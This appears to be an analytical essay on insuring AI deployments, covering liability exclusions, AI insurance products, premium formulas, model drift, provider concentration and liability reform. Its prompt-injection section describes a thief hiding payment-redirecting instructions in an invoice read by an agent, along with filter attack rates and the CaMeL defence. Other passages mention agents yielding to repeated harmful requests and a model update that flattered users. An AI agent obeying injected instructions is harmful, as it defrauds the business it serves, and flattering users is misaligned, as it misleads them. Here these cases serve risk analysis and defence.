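Most US insurers build their general liability policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48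 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products and finished work.

The exclusion forms may apply to much more than chatbots. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that they define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods on a production line. The system produces no text, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, as is an AI-controlled forklift's decision not to stop. A policyholder would reply that this reading makes the word "generative" meaningless, and would have a fair chance of winning because courts tend to read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

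The words "arising out of" could matter even more. In Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, an insurance marketplace called Trades Coverage warns that a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to. Suppose a manager at the warehouse company asks a chatbot to draft a cleaning rota, the rota leaves a wet floor unattended, and a visitor slips. On a loose reading, the injury arose out of generative AI because the rota contributed to it. A stricter court might ask whether the chatbot made a mistake that a human planner wouldn't have made. The warehouse company would want wording like the causal version of its forklift policy, under which the insurer must prove that the AI caused the loss.

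Some insurers have gone further than ISO. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that W. R. Berkley filed for directors' liability, professional liability and similar policies. Another Berkley filing excludes any use, deployment or development of AI. Insurers of architects and engineers have written exclusions for AI-generated drawings, specifications and code.

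Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had all filed by April. A filing record shows that an insurer can use a form in a particular state, and one insurer can produce dozens of records without attaching the form to any policy. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to AI underwriters, makes this point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Rosanes's headline therefore goes further than the evidence. A coverage lawyer told Jergler that it may stay unclear how widely the exclusions are used until policies come up for renewal. By November, *Why your clients probably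 aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

### Four products that cover AI by name

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018 to back the performance guarantees that vendors of AI models give their customers. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its model will spot at least 95% of damaged parcels. If the model spots only 91%, the customer can claim without proving that anybody was careless. Because the main evidence is a measurement, the parties need to agree beforehand on how to take it.

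Leung and colleagues report that the premium for aiSure rises with how much customers use the model, that each guarantee has its own limit, and that regular reports let Munich Re notice when several models start to underperform. aiSure is an insured version of the warranties that security companies offer. It should be easier to claim on than Sophos's warranty because payment depends on the model's score rather than on the customer having met a long list of requirements.

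Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell liability insurance, so a low score alone wouldn't normally be enough for a claim. All three are *managing general agents*, firms that design and sell policies while insurers take most or all of the risk.

Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. It advertises "AI model error" and "AI agent failure" as events that trigger coverage. It also sells a product warranty that vendors use to win customers, and it draws on public catalogues of AI security threats to price the warranty.

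AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover for losses such as false statements by an AI agent, copyright infringement and data leaks. It ties the cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a company must have safeguards such as filters that compare an agent's answers with its sources. The agent must also reach set scores in quarterly outside tests. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

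Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three better-known frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 sets pass marks. The international standard ISO 42001 (from a different ISO, the International Organization for Standardization) doesn't mention false statements by AI and leaves companies to define their own checks. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. They disclose this and cite the published text of each standard, so readers can check the comparison. Only claims data could show whether agents that pass AIUC-1 cause fewer losses than those that fail, and AIUC has been selling cover for less than two years.

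Like Sherlock, AIUC sells both assurance and insurance. Sherlock may have to pay claims itself, but AIUC is a managing agent, and managing agents mostly earn commission. How much AIUC would lose by certifying a bad AI agent therefore depends on its agreements with the insurers that back it.

Testudo, backed by Lloyd's of London, began selling cover to mid-sized companies in January 2026. Leung and colleagues list no coverage limit or required audit for it.

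These limits are small for large businesses. Trout and colleagues estimate that the biggest deployments will need ten to a hundred times the $50 million in coverage now on offer.

### Counting what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They compared 55 threats, such as false statements, deepfake fraud and hidden instructions that hijack an agent, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded or having no public position, using AI models to help find sources.

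No public position was available for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, 53% were coded affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded. AIUC's policy was coded affirmative for 44 threats, Armilla's for 30, Testudo's for 22 and aiSure for 12.

The researchers warn that these codes measure what insurers claim in public and don't predict what they would pay. The coders marked a threat as affirmative if a product page named it, even though they hadn't seen the contract. They did the same when general wording, such as "AI agent failure", plausibly included the threat, so vague advertising could raise a product's score. AIUC's 44 against aiSure's 12 could mean that AIUC covers much more, or that Munich Re describes its product more precisely. Most codes were affirmative partly because 14 of the 26 items in the sample were affirmative products.

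No insurer in the study has published a claims record for its AI cover. As a partial substitute, Leung and colleagues cite their companion paper, which matched the threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products claimed to cover *model drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products claimed to cover it. Drift could still be harmful, because a model that gets slightly worse each month rarely makes the news, and the customer may not notice either.

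### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for pricing AI cover:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

**Severity** is the cost of a typical claim. Insurers can estimate it from similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies a copyrighted text leads to about the same legal costs as an employee who does. **Probability** is the chance of a claim each time someone uses the system. The report suggests estimating it from performance tests because there are so few past claims. **Exposure** is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's revenue, but the number of requests to the model would be more accurate.

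The next two terms are multipliers. **System specification** adjusts the price for features such as how much the agent can do without approval and how strong its safeguards are. **Sector** raises the price where mistakes cost more, as in finance. The **accumulation loading** charges for accumulation risk. The formula has no term for expenses, so the profit margin has to cover them.

Suppose the warehouse company uses an AI model to prepare customs declarations from suppliers' paperwork. In a test on 20,000 documents, the model made 20 serious errors, or 0.1%. If one in 50 serious errors leads to a claim, that error rate produces one claim per 50,000 declarations. All of these figures are invented.

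| Term | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | £10,000 | |
| Probability | 1 in 50,000 | |
| Exposure | 200,000 declarations a year | £40,000 |
| System specification | 0.9, because staff check the most valuable shipments | £36,000 |
| Sector | 1.2, because customs disputes are expensive to defend | £43,200 |
| Accumulation loading | 1.25 | £54,000 |
| Profit and expenses | 20% of the premium | **£67,500** |

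The discount for staff checks is fair only if the test excluded those checks. If staff corrected the model's errors during the test, the 0.1% would already reflect those corrections, and the insurer would be counting them twice. The same goes for any other safeguard that was switched on during testing.

The estimate is also based on only twenty errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.15%, which would put the premium between about £41,000 and £104,000.

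The accumulation loading is the hardest term to justify. In the earlier example of a hundred policies, the right multiplier would have been 1.9 if the systems relied on separate assumptions and 5.9 if they all relied on the same one. The insurer can't determine which multiplier to use by testing one company's model.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, add the charge for bad years instead of multiplying by it. If E is the insurer's expected payment and T is its average payment in the worst 5% of outcomes, then

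premium = 1.15 × E + 0.06 × (T − E)

where 15% is for expenses and profit and 6% is the yearly cost of holding capital. With E at £43,200 and T at £400,000, the customs model would cost about £71,000 to insure. If T were £2 million, the premium would be about £167,000 with the same expected payment. This handles a rare, very large claim better than a fixed multiplier does. But T describes one company's claims, so the insurer would still have to add something for claims that arrive together.

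### When the documents change

Suppose 18,000 of the test documents were printed and 2,000 were handwritten. The model made nine errors on the printed ones (0.05%) and eleven on the handwritten ones (0.55%). Then the warehouse company wins a large new customer, and handwritten documents rise from 10% to 40% of the total.

The overall error rate rises to 0.25%, two and a half times the tested rate. Expected claims rise from £43,200 to £108,000 a year, so the insurer can expect to lose money on its £67,500 premium even before expenses. The right premium would now be about £169,000.

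The model hasn't changed, and its accuracy on each kind of document is the same as in the test. The false assumption was that the company's documents would keep resembling the test documents. A second test on the same 20,000 documents wouldn't reveal the problem, because the result would still be about 0.1%. Quarterly testing catches this kind of drift only if the testers collect new documents each time.

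The insurer could require, as a condition of cover, that no more than 15% of documents are handwritten. That would be fairly reasonable, since the company can count them. Or the insurer could charge separately for each kind of document, so that the premium rises with the risk and the company never loses its cover by accidentally exceeding the limit.

### Why drift calls for shorter policies

An insurer that sets a premium once a year bears the cost of any drift until renewal. Shorter policies limit that cost but mean more tests and paperwork. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki work out the best compromise. In their model, each renewal includes retraining, which restores the system's original quality. If a renewal costs C, and the yearly cost of the extra risk grows steadily at a rate s, the best time between renewals is

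T = √(2C ÷ s)

The method for calculating what it costs the insured firm to hold capital against worse bad years also works for an insurer whose expected claims are growing. If the share of handwritten documents rises steadily from 10% to 40% over a year, expected claims grow by £64,800. Retraining, retesting and a new policy cost £8,100 and bring the error rate back to 0.1%, after which the drift starts again.

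| Time between renewals | Renewal costs per year | Extra claims per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | £8,100 | £32,400 | £40,500 |
| 6 months | £16,200 | £16,200 | £32,400 |
| 3 months | £32,400 | £8,100 | £40,500 |

The formula gives six months. If the drift were four times as fast, the best interval would only halve, to three months, because of the square root.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply their model to software that reads mammograms. The software scores each image, and the hospital calls a patient back if the score is above a threshold. They assume a renewal costs 5% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. For routine screening, the best policy lasts about 25 months if the software's ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue decays at 10% a year, and about 12 months if it decays at 60% a year. For patients who already have symptoms, the figures are 32 and 25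 months.

The hospital can slow the growth in risk by choosing a new threshold as the software gets worse. For patients with symptoms, this lengthens the best policy to 46 months under slow drift and removes the case for renewal under fast drift. The hospital can always call back everyone, at an implied cost of about $13 million a year, based on the researchers' figures, compared with $10 million in bad years at the start. The possible loss therefore cannot rise far above its original level, and retraining is no longer worth its price to the insured firm, which bears the cost of the extra risk in this model. But patients would have many needless biopsies because the software barely worked.

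The threshold makes a good condition of cover because an insurer can name a value, require logs that record it, and refuse claims from decisions that used another one. In the case study, losses in bad years were 77% higher for screening, and nearly four times as high for patients with symptoms, when the threshold was chosen to give the most correct answers rather than to limit those losses. But requiring the loss-limiting threshold wouldn't suit every buyer, since some hospitals would spend more on extra call-backs than they saved.

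### What a passed test leaves open

Underwriters can't just reuse their cyber security questions for AI. Kenneally told Hinton that in 329 of 357 public AI incidents, no standard security control would have helped. Her company benefits from that conclusion, and public incidents aren't a random sample of losses, but the reasoning is sound. For example, multi-factor authentication can't show that an AI agent filled in the right form, even if it shows who gave the agent access to the customs system.

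Trout and colleagues recommend several kinds of tests, including performance tests, which imitate normal use, as the customs test did, and *red teaming*, in which people try to make the system misbehave. A claim could be worse than anything a red team finds, although their report suggests using the worst result as a ceiling. If a red team fails to extract customer data in two weeks, it has shown only that it couldn't do so in that time with its methods. An attacker may have more time or a newer trick, and the report notes that an agent that at first refuses a harmful request may give in by the tenth attempt.

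Relying on a passed test also means assuming that the company will keep the same model version and permissions, and that its staff will keep checking the model's work as carefully. Most tests cover only one agent, but when many agents interact, they can fail in ways that none of them would alone. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study these failures full time.

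Permissions matter especially, because an agent that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses if it has access to live financial records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes pricing cover from logs of what an agent does, for which customer and with what at stake. On simulated customers, charging one price for the product gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and pricing from logs cut this to $569. But the "true" losses were set by the researchers' own rules, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover their assumptions. On 5,000 real coding logs, when one failed task was compared with one successful task, the risk score correctly identified the failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

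### Three companies behind most of the market

Most AI deployments rely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. An insurer with a thousand AI customers in different industries may therefore have only a few separate risks. According to Leung and colleagues, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large loss, but can't easily price a mistake by a model provider that affects many customers at once.

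An insurer's tests of an AI product can become outdated when the provider changes the underlying model. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many people found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Any insurer that had tested a product built on GPT-4o before the change was covering a somewhat different product that week. A provider can also retire a model, which forces its customers to switch to one that nobody has tested for their purposes.

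Many software developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. This helps if the first provider goes offline, but not if its model becomes slightly less reliable, because the model still responds and nothing triggers the switch. Providers have fixed serious flaws quickly, which is a better reason for optimism than the backups. So far, no shared failure has caused a major insured loss.

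Insurers protect themselves mainly by setting low coverage limits and excluding losses that start with the model provider. AIUC-1 doesn't address this risk because it has no controls for model providers. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers an insurer's combined losses from a provider's failure.

The exclusion for provider failures could remove much of the cover a customer thinks it has bought. Suppose the customs model invents a tariff code and the warehouse company has to compensate a client. The policy covers false statements by AI but excludes failures of the underlying model. Most invented facts come from the underlying model, though the company's own instructions or an out-of-date list of codes could also cause the error. To find the cause, an investigator would have to run the same request on the provider's model without the company's additions, which requires good logs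 and may be impossible if the provider has retired that version.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the insurer will probably have to pay, because insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies. If the insurer can prove that the provider's model was at fault, the company will seek compensation from the provider. Xu and colleagues note that providers' terms often disclaim liability for such losses.

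## Whether stronger AI guarantees could earn better terms

Cyber insurers are said to give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Suppose an insurer offers the same discount for rigorous verification to a developer of AI agents that pays $200,000 a year for liability insurance. The developer would save $50,000 a year, so verification that costs $400,000 would take eight years to pay for itself through lower premiums alone.

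Even that is optimistic, because the wait grows to about 17 years if the developer could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere. Few AI products last that long. If rechecking each new version of the agent costs more than $50,000 a year, the discount never covers the cost.

### What else verification could earn

Verification might improve other terms besides the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit. At 2%, the developer's $200,000 premium buys a limit of $10 million. The table lists some other possible benefits, with invented figures.

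| What verification brings | Gain per year | Time to recover $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower premium only | $50,000 | 8 years |
| Lower premium, and $150,000 less in uninsured losses | $200,000 | 2 years |
| Lower premium, and a $20 million limit that wins a large customer | $200,000 | 2 years |
| Lower premium, and two extra sales that each earn $100,000 a year | $250,000 | 19 months |
| Cover for a product that nobody would otherwise insure | $600,000 | 8 months |

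In the third row, the new customer brings in $300,000 a year in profit but insists on the higher limit, and the extra $10 million of cover costs $150,000 at the discounted rate.

The last row is the most dramatic, and it may be realistic for some developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. It also argues that many American businesses effectively can't do anything they can't insure.

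Some evidence suggests that buyers reward promises too. In late 2023 Microsoft agreed to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar offers within months. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors bought insurance so they could do the same.

Uninsured losses fall only if the verification is right about how the agent behaves. The developer could get all the other gains from a certificate that convinced an insurer or a customer, even if its assumptions were false.

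### A filter that usually works

Trout and colleagues describe two safeguards that underwriters should price differently. Both defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and the untrusted text as a single stream, and there is no known way to make it reliably obey only the request (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

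The warehouse company might have an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. A thief could send an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different bank account.

One defence is a filter that looks for hidden instructions and blocks suspicious actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic combined two such layers with its Opus 5 model, and that attacks then failed in all 129 test scenarios for web-browsing agents. Without the layers, 3.7% succeeded. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

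These are very good results, but an underwriter should be careful with the zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3%. Real attackers can also try many times. For an Anthropic model released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attacks on one kind of agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Later models do much better, but a success rate is still of little use to an underwriter who doesn't know how many attempts it allows for. Anthropic wrote of an earlier browser agent that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

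### A guarantee under stated conditions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the hidden text. For the invoice agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. A *privileged* model sees only the company's request, such as "pay this week's invoices", and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the invoices and extracts the amounts and account numbers. It can't make payments or use any other tool.
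3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each payment, the interpreter checks a rule, for instance that the account is on the company's list of approved suppliers.

The thief's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It may make that model return the wrong account number, but the rule then blocks the payment or requires an employee to approve it.

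The guarantee doesn't cover every prompt injection. Hidden text on a real supplier's invoice could make the quarantined model report £90,000 instead of £9,000, and a rule about accounts wouldn't catch that. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that the design trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions and the output of some tools. If an employee pastes a fraudster's email into the request, the privileged model will read it. Someone must also write the rules and keep them up to date, which makes Willison nervous after two decades in application security. Willison adds that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

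CaMeL can also make an agent less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in *AgentDojo*, a standard set of test tasks and attacks for AI agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. But Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes only 67% of tasks and complain about the cost of running two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the loss of usefulness should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

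### What the underwriter would have to check

Say thieves send the warehouse company 500 doctored invoices a year. A filter misses one in 1,000, and each missed invoice costs the company £100,000, so the expected loss is £50,000 a year. CaMeL prevents all of these thefts while the conditions hold. If a condition is false, the company loses an average of £500,000 before anyone notices.

An underwriter who sees a 10% chance that a condition is false would calculate the same expected loss for CaMeL, £50,000, and should give no discount for it. At 2%, the expected loss is £10,000. The whole case for charging less therefore rests on whatever evidence brings the 10% down to 2%, and the word "guarantee" in a brochure isn't such evidence. The underwriter would want to know:

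- **Whether every payment goes through the interpreter.** If engineers left a second route to the bank for testing, the guarantee doesn't cover it.
- **Who can change the list of approved suppliers.** If the agent can add a supplier because an email asks it to, a thief will do that first.
- **What the rules leave out**, such as the size of a payment.
- **How employees handle blocked payments.** Someone who approves 200 in a row, at two seconds each, isn't checking them.

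All of these can change soon after the policy starts. The insurer would need logs of new tools, changes to the rules and the list, and employees' approvals, and it could require the company to report important changes. A change of model matters less with CaMeL than with a filter, because CaMeL's interpreter applies the same rules whichever models the company uses, while a filter's test score may be out of date as soon as the model behind it changes.

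*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with a check that runs before the agent acts. It translates the agent's plan into a mathematical model and searches every path through it for a violation of a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it returns the path to the agent so that the agent can repair the plan. An insurer could ask for the results as a record of what was proved about each plan. But the system can also use a language model to translate written requirements into formal ones, and if that translation is wrong, the proof will be valid for a different requirement from the one intended.

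Underwriters may prefer a cheaper option to both defences, which Trout and colleagues call the "rule of two". An agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. An agent that reads invoices but can't pay them is much less convenient, but an auditor can check its permissions in an afternoon.

The two defences probably also deserve different charges for accumulation risk. When thousands of companies use the same provider's filter, one new trick could defeat it at all of them within a week. Companies that use CaMeL might share a bug in the interpreter, but they write their own rules, so their mistakes in those rules should vary more, unless they all copy the same template.

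### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who have all worked for the insurance firm AIUC, think insurers would do this kind of work because they profit from it. An insurer that measures risk well and keeps its customers' losses down can charge less and sell more, so it has a reason to set standards, pay for safety research and audit customers. Their examples include the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick, and the American car insurers' institute, which rated cars for crash safety and lobbied for airbags. They credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. The institute may have contributed, but most of that fall happened before it opened in 1959.

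Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI insurers to set premiums mostly by a customer's revenue and industry, as they say cyber insurers did. Such prices can keep an insurer solvent, but they lead customers to expect no savings from safety work.

Their first reason is **scarce data**. Companies don't have to report most AI failures and would rather hide them, so the public record is small and unrepresentative. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that insurers can test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. This reply works well for frequent mistakes, such as wrong tariff codes on customs forms, but poorly for rare disasters, because a test that produces no disaster doesn't show how often one would happen.

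Both sides agree that after a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stop investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case victims use it in court. The insurer then loses the evidence it needs to learn which safeguards work. Both sides would fix this with disclosure laws, so the insurance camp concedes that the market won't produce the data by itself.

Fast change makes old data less useful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to the surge in ransomware that surprised cyber insurers. To address this, Trout proposes continuous testing and monitoring, and a minimum safety standard that must be met before a policy is sold. That seems workable when the safety argument depends on a few conditions that someone can monitor, as with CaMeL, but less so when the only evidence is that an earlier model passed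 earlier tests.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers competing on price to give in to pressure for undemanding assessments, as cyber insurers did. Trout largely accepts this, noting in the 2025 article that an insurer can spend money on making a customer safer and a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium. An insurer entering a new market may also underprice on purpose to gather claims data. Trout argues that crude prices are still useful, because a premium that rises with the size of the business discourages companies from deploying too much AI too quickly. That may be true, but a developer whose premium depends only on size gets no discount for a better guarantee. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether verification would earn a discount in a competitive market.

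The hardest objection is that some losses would exceed any policy limit or company's assets. Suppose a developer has $5 billion to lose, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the total expected harm by $50 million a year. It would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

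Trout thinks these are the risks where insurers could do the most good, because an insurer with a lot to lose will study the danger and insist on safeguards. But insurers avoid such risks by default. Trout reports that they have already balked at covering OpenAI and Anthropic for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require reports, audits and tests directly, though they admit that regulators would struggle with many of the same unknowns.

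### Mandatory cover

A government could require AI developers to buy insurance, and Trout's 2025 article compares two versions of such a mandate. Under a broad, shallow mandate, many companies would need policies of around $100 million, and insurers could exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would meet the requirement with *pure captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would have a reason to check anything. This version would mostly reward companies for having a certificate of insurance.

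Trout prefers a mandate that would require only a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use captives (insurers they own), and their insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $200 million a year.

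To fill that gap, the developers could form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or the government could force insurers into a joint pool. American nuclear plants have both a mutual and a joint pool. Members of a mutual understand the technology and have reason to watch each other, since they pay for each other's accidents.

The deep version comes much closer to rewarding true assumptions, because somebody loses $2 billion if they are false. But it still falls short in the $100 billion example, where the $20 million safeguard would save a $2 billion insurer only $1 million a year. An insurer might still correct a developer's overconfidence, which is a large part of Trout's case. The wind farms in the J101 dispute illustrate a weakness of mutuals. If every member believes the same wrong thing, their joint insurer will probably believe it too.

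Insurance also depends on legal liability, because a liability insurer compensates victims only when the company it covers owes them money. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance alone won't make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

### Liability reform

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider punitive damages for risks too large to insure. An essay in Noema compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which courts already impose strict liability.

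Of these proposals, strict liability most directly rewards developers whose assumptions are true. A developer whose assumption fails owes the same damages regardless of what certificate it holds or how reasonable the assumption looked. Trout favours strict liability for catastrophes partly because, under negligence, a company usually escapes liability by following its industry's normal practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that practice to stay undemanding.

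There is some historical support for this. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though not all of the decline was due to insurers, because machinery was also improving.

The proposal for punitive damages is meant to cover disasters that would bankrupt a company. In the $100 billion example, the developer can't pay the last $95 billion. If one in 100 accidents of a certain kind turned into such a disaster, a court could add about $960 million to the damages for each of the other 99, and the developer would start paying for the disaster before it happened. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, those damages are ten times too high, and nobody has the data to tell a jury which rate is right. Some states also forbid insurance for punitive damages, so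 an insurer there would have less reason to care about near misses.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that broad strict liability could leave victims worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if companies also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for a second set of cover through higher prices. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by LexBlog, the extra safety has to be worth more than this extra cost. This is a serious argument against strict liability for every minor injury, but it is weaker for catastrophes, where victims' own insurance would probably fall far short.

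Legislators have mostly moved away from liability. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI developers liable for harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards and limits penalties to $1 million, even when a major incident kills more than 50 people. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. SB 53 could still help insurers by giving underwriters statements about safeguards to compare with their own findings.

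### Independent verifiers

Another California bill, SB 813, did become law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the secretary of state entered it into the statute book on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary system of organisations that assess AI models and must meet requirements for expertise, methods and independence from the models' developers.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers much more protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. A victim could have rebutted this only by proving that the developer was careless. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, doesn't mention any such protection in its list of what the new law does.

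The presumption would have saved developers enough in negligence claims to cover the cost of the certificate. If a developer expected to pay $2 million a year in claims and the presumption halved its victims' chances of winning, the developer would save $1 million a year from the day it got the certificate. It would save that much whether or not the verifier had checked the assumptions that mattered, so developers would shop for the most lenient verifier.

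A legislature could write a better version, which would make a certificate worth roughly as much as the checking behind it. The law could apply the presumption only while the certificate's conditions held, and require the developer to prove from its logs that they did. The developer of the invoice agent, for example, would lose its protection if it had let the agent add suppliers from emails. The state could also stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers, as the researchers did with factories and their auditors in Gujarat.

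Without legal protection, a verifier has to persuade insurers and buyers that its approval means something. This removes the worst incentive, but also the easiest reason to pay $400,000 for verification. A voluntary scheme could easily end up with few customers, or with customers who mainly want a badge for their websites. Insurers could prevent that by publishing the premium discount they give for each verifier's approval and updating it as claims come in.

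### A public backstop

No private insurer will cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think private markets could cover losses from AI catastrophes of up to the low tens of billions, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover above that.

The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants without cover and insurers wouldn't sell it. Today each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what happens beyond it. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

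The second layer is the most interesting part for AI because every operator pays when any operator's safety case turns out to be wrong, which gives each a reason to check the others' assumptions before an accident. But more than 90 reactors share the cost, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion.

A cap on liability removes a company's financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Trout doubts that this matters much if the cap is high enough, because a company facing a $16 billion loss is already doing most of what it can to prevent harm. That is plausible for a nuclear operator with one kind of accident to prevent, but an AI developer has to decide which of many possible disasters to study. It may neglect those that, because of the cap, would cost it no more than a smaller accident.

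How the government charges for its share matters as much as the cap. The US pays for some oil spills from a fund financed by a flat tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. An AI fund built like that would compensate victims but wouldn't reward companies for true assumptions or certificates. If the government charged by risk instead, it would need the same evidence as the invoice agent's underwriter, including who can change the list and how quickly people click "approve".
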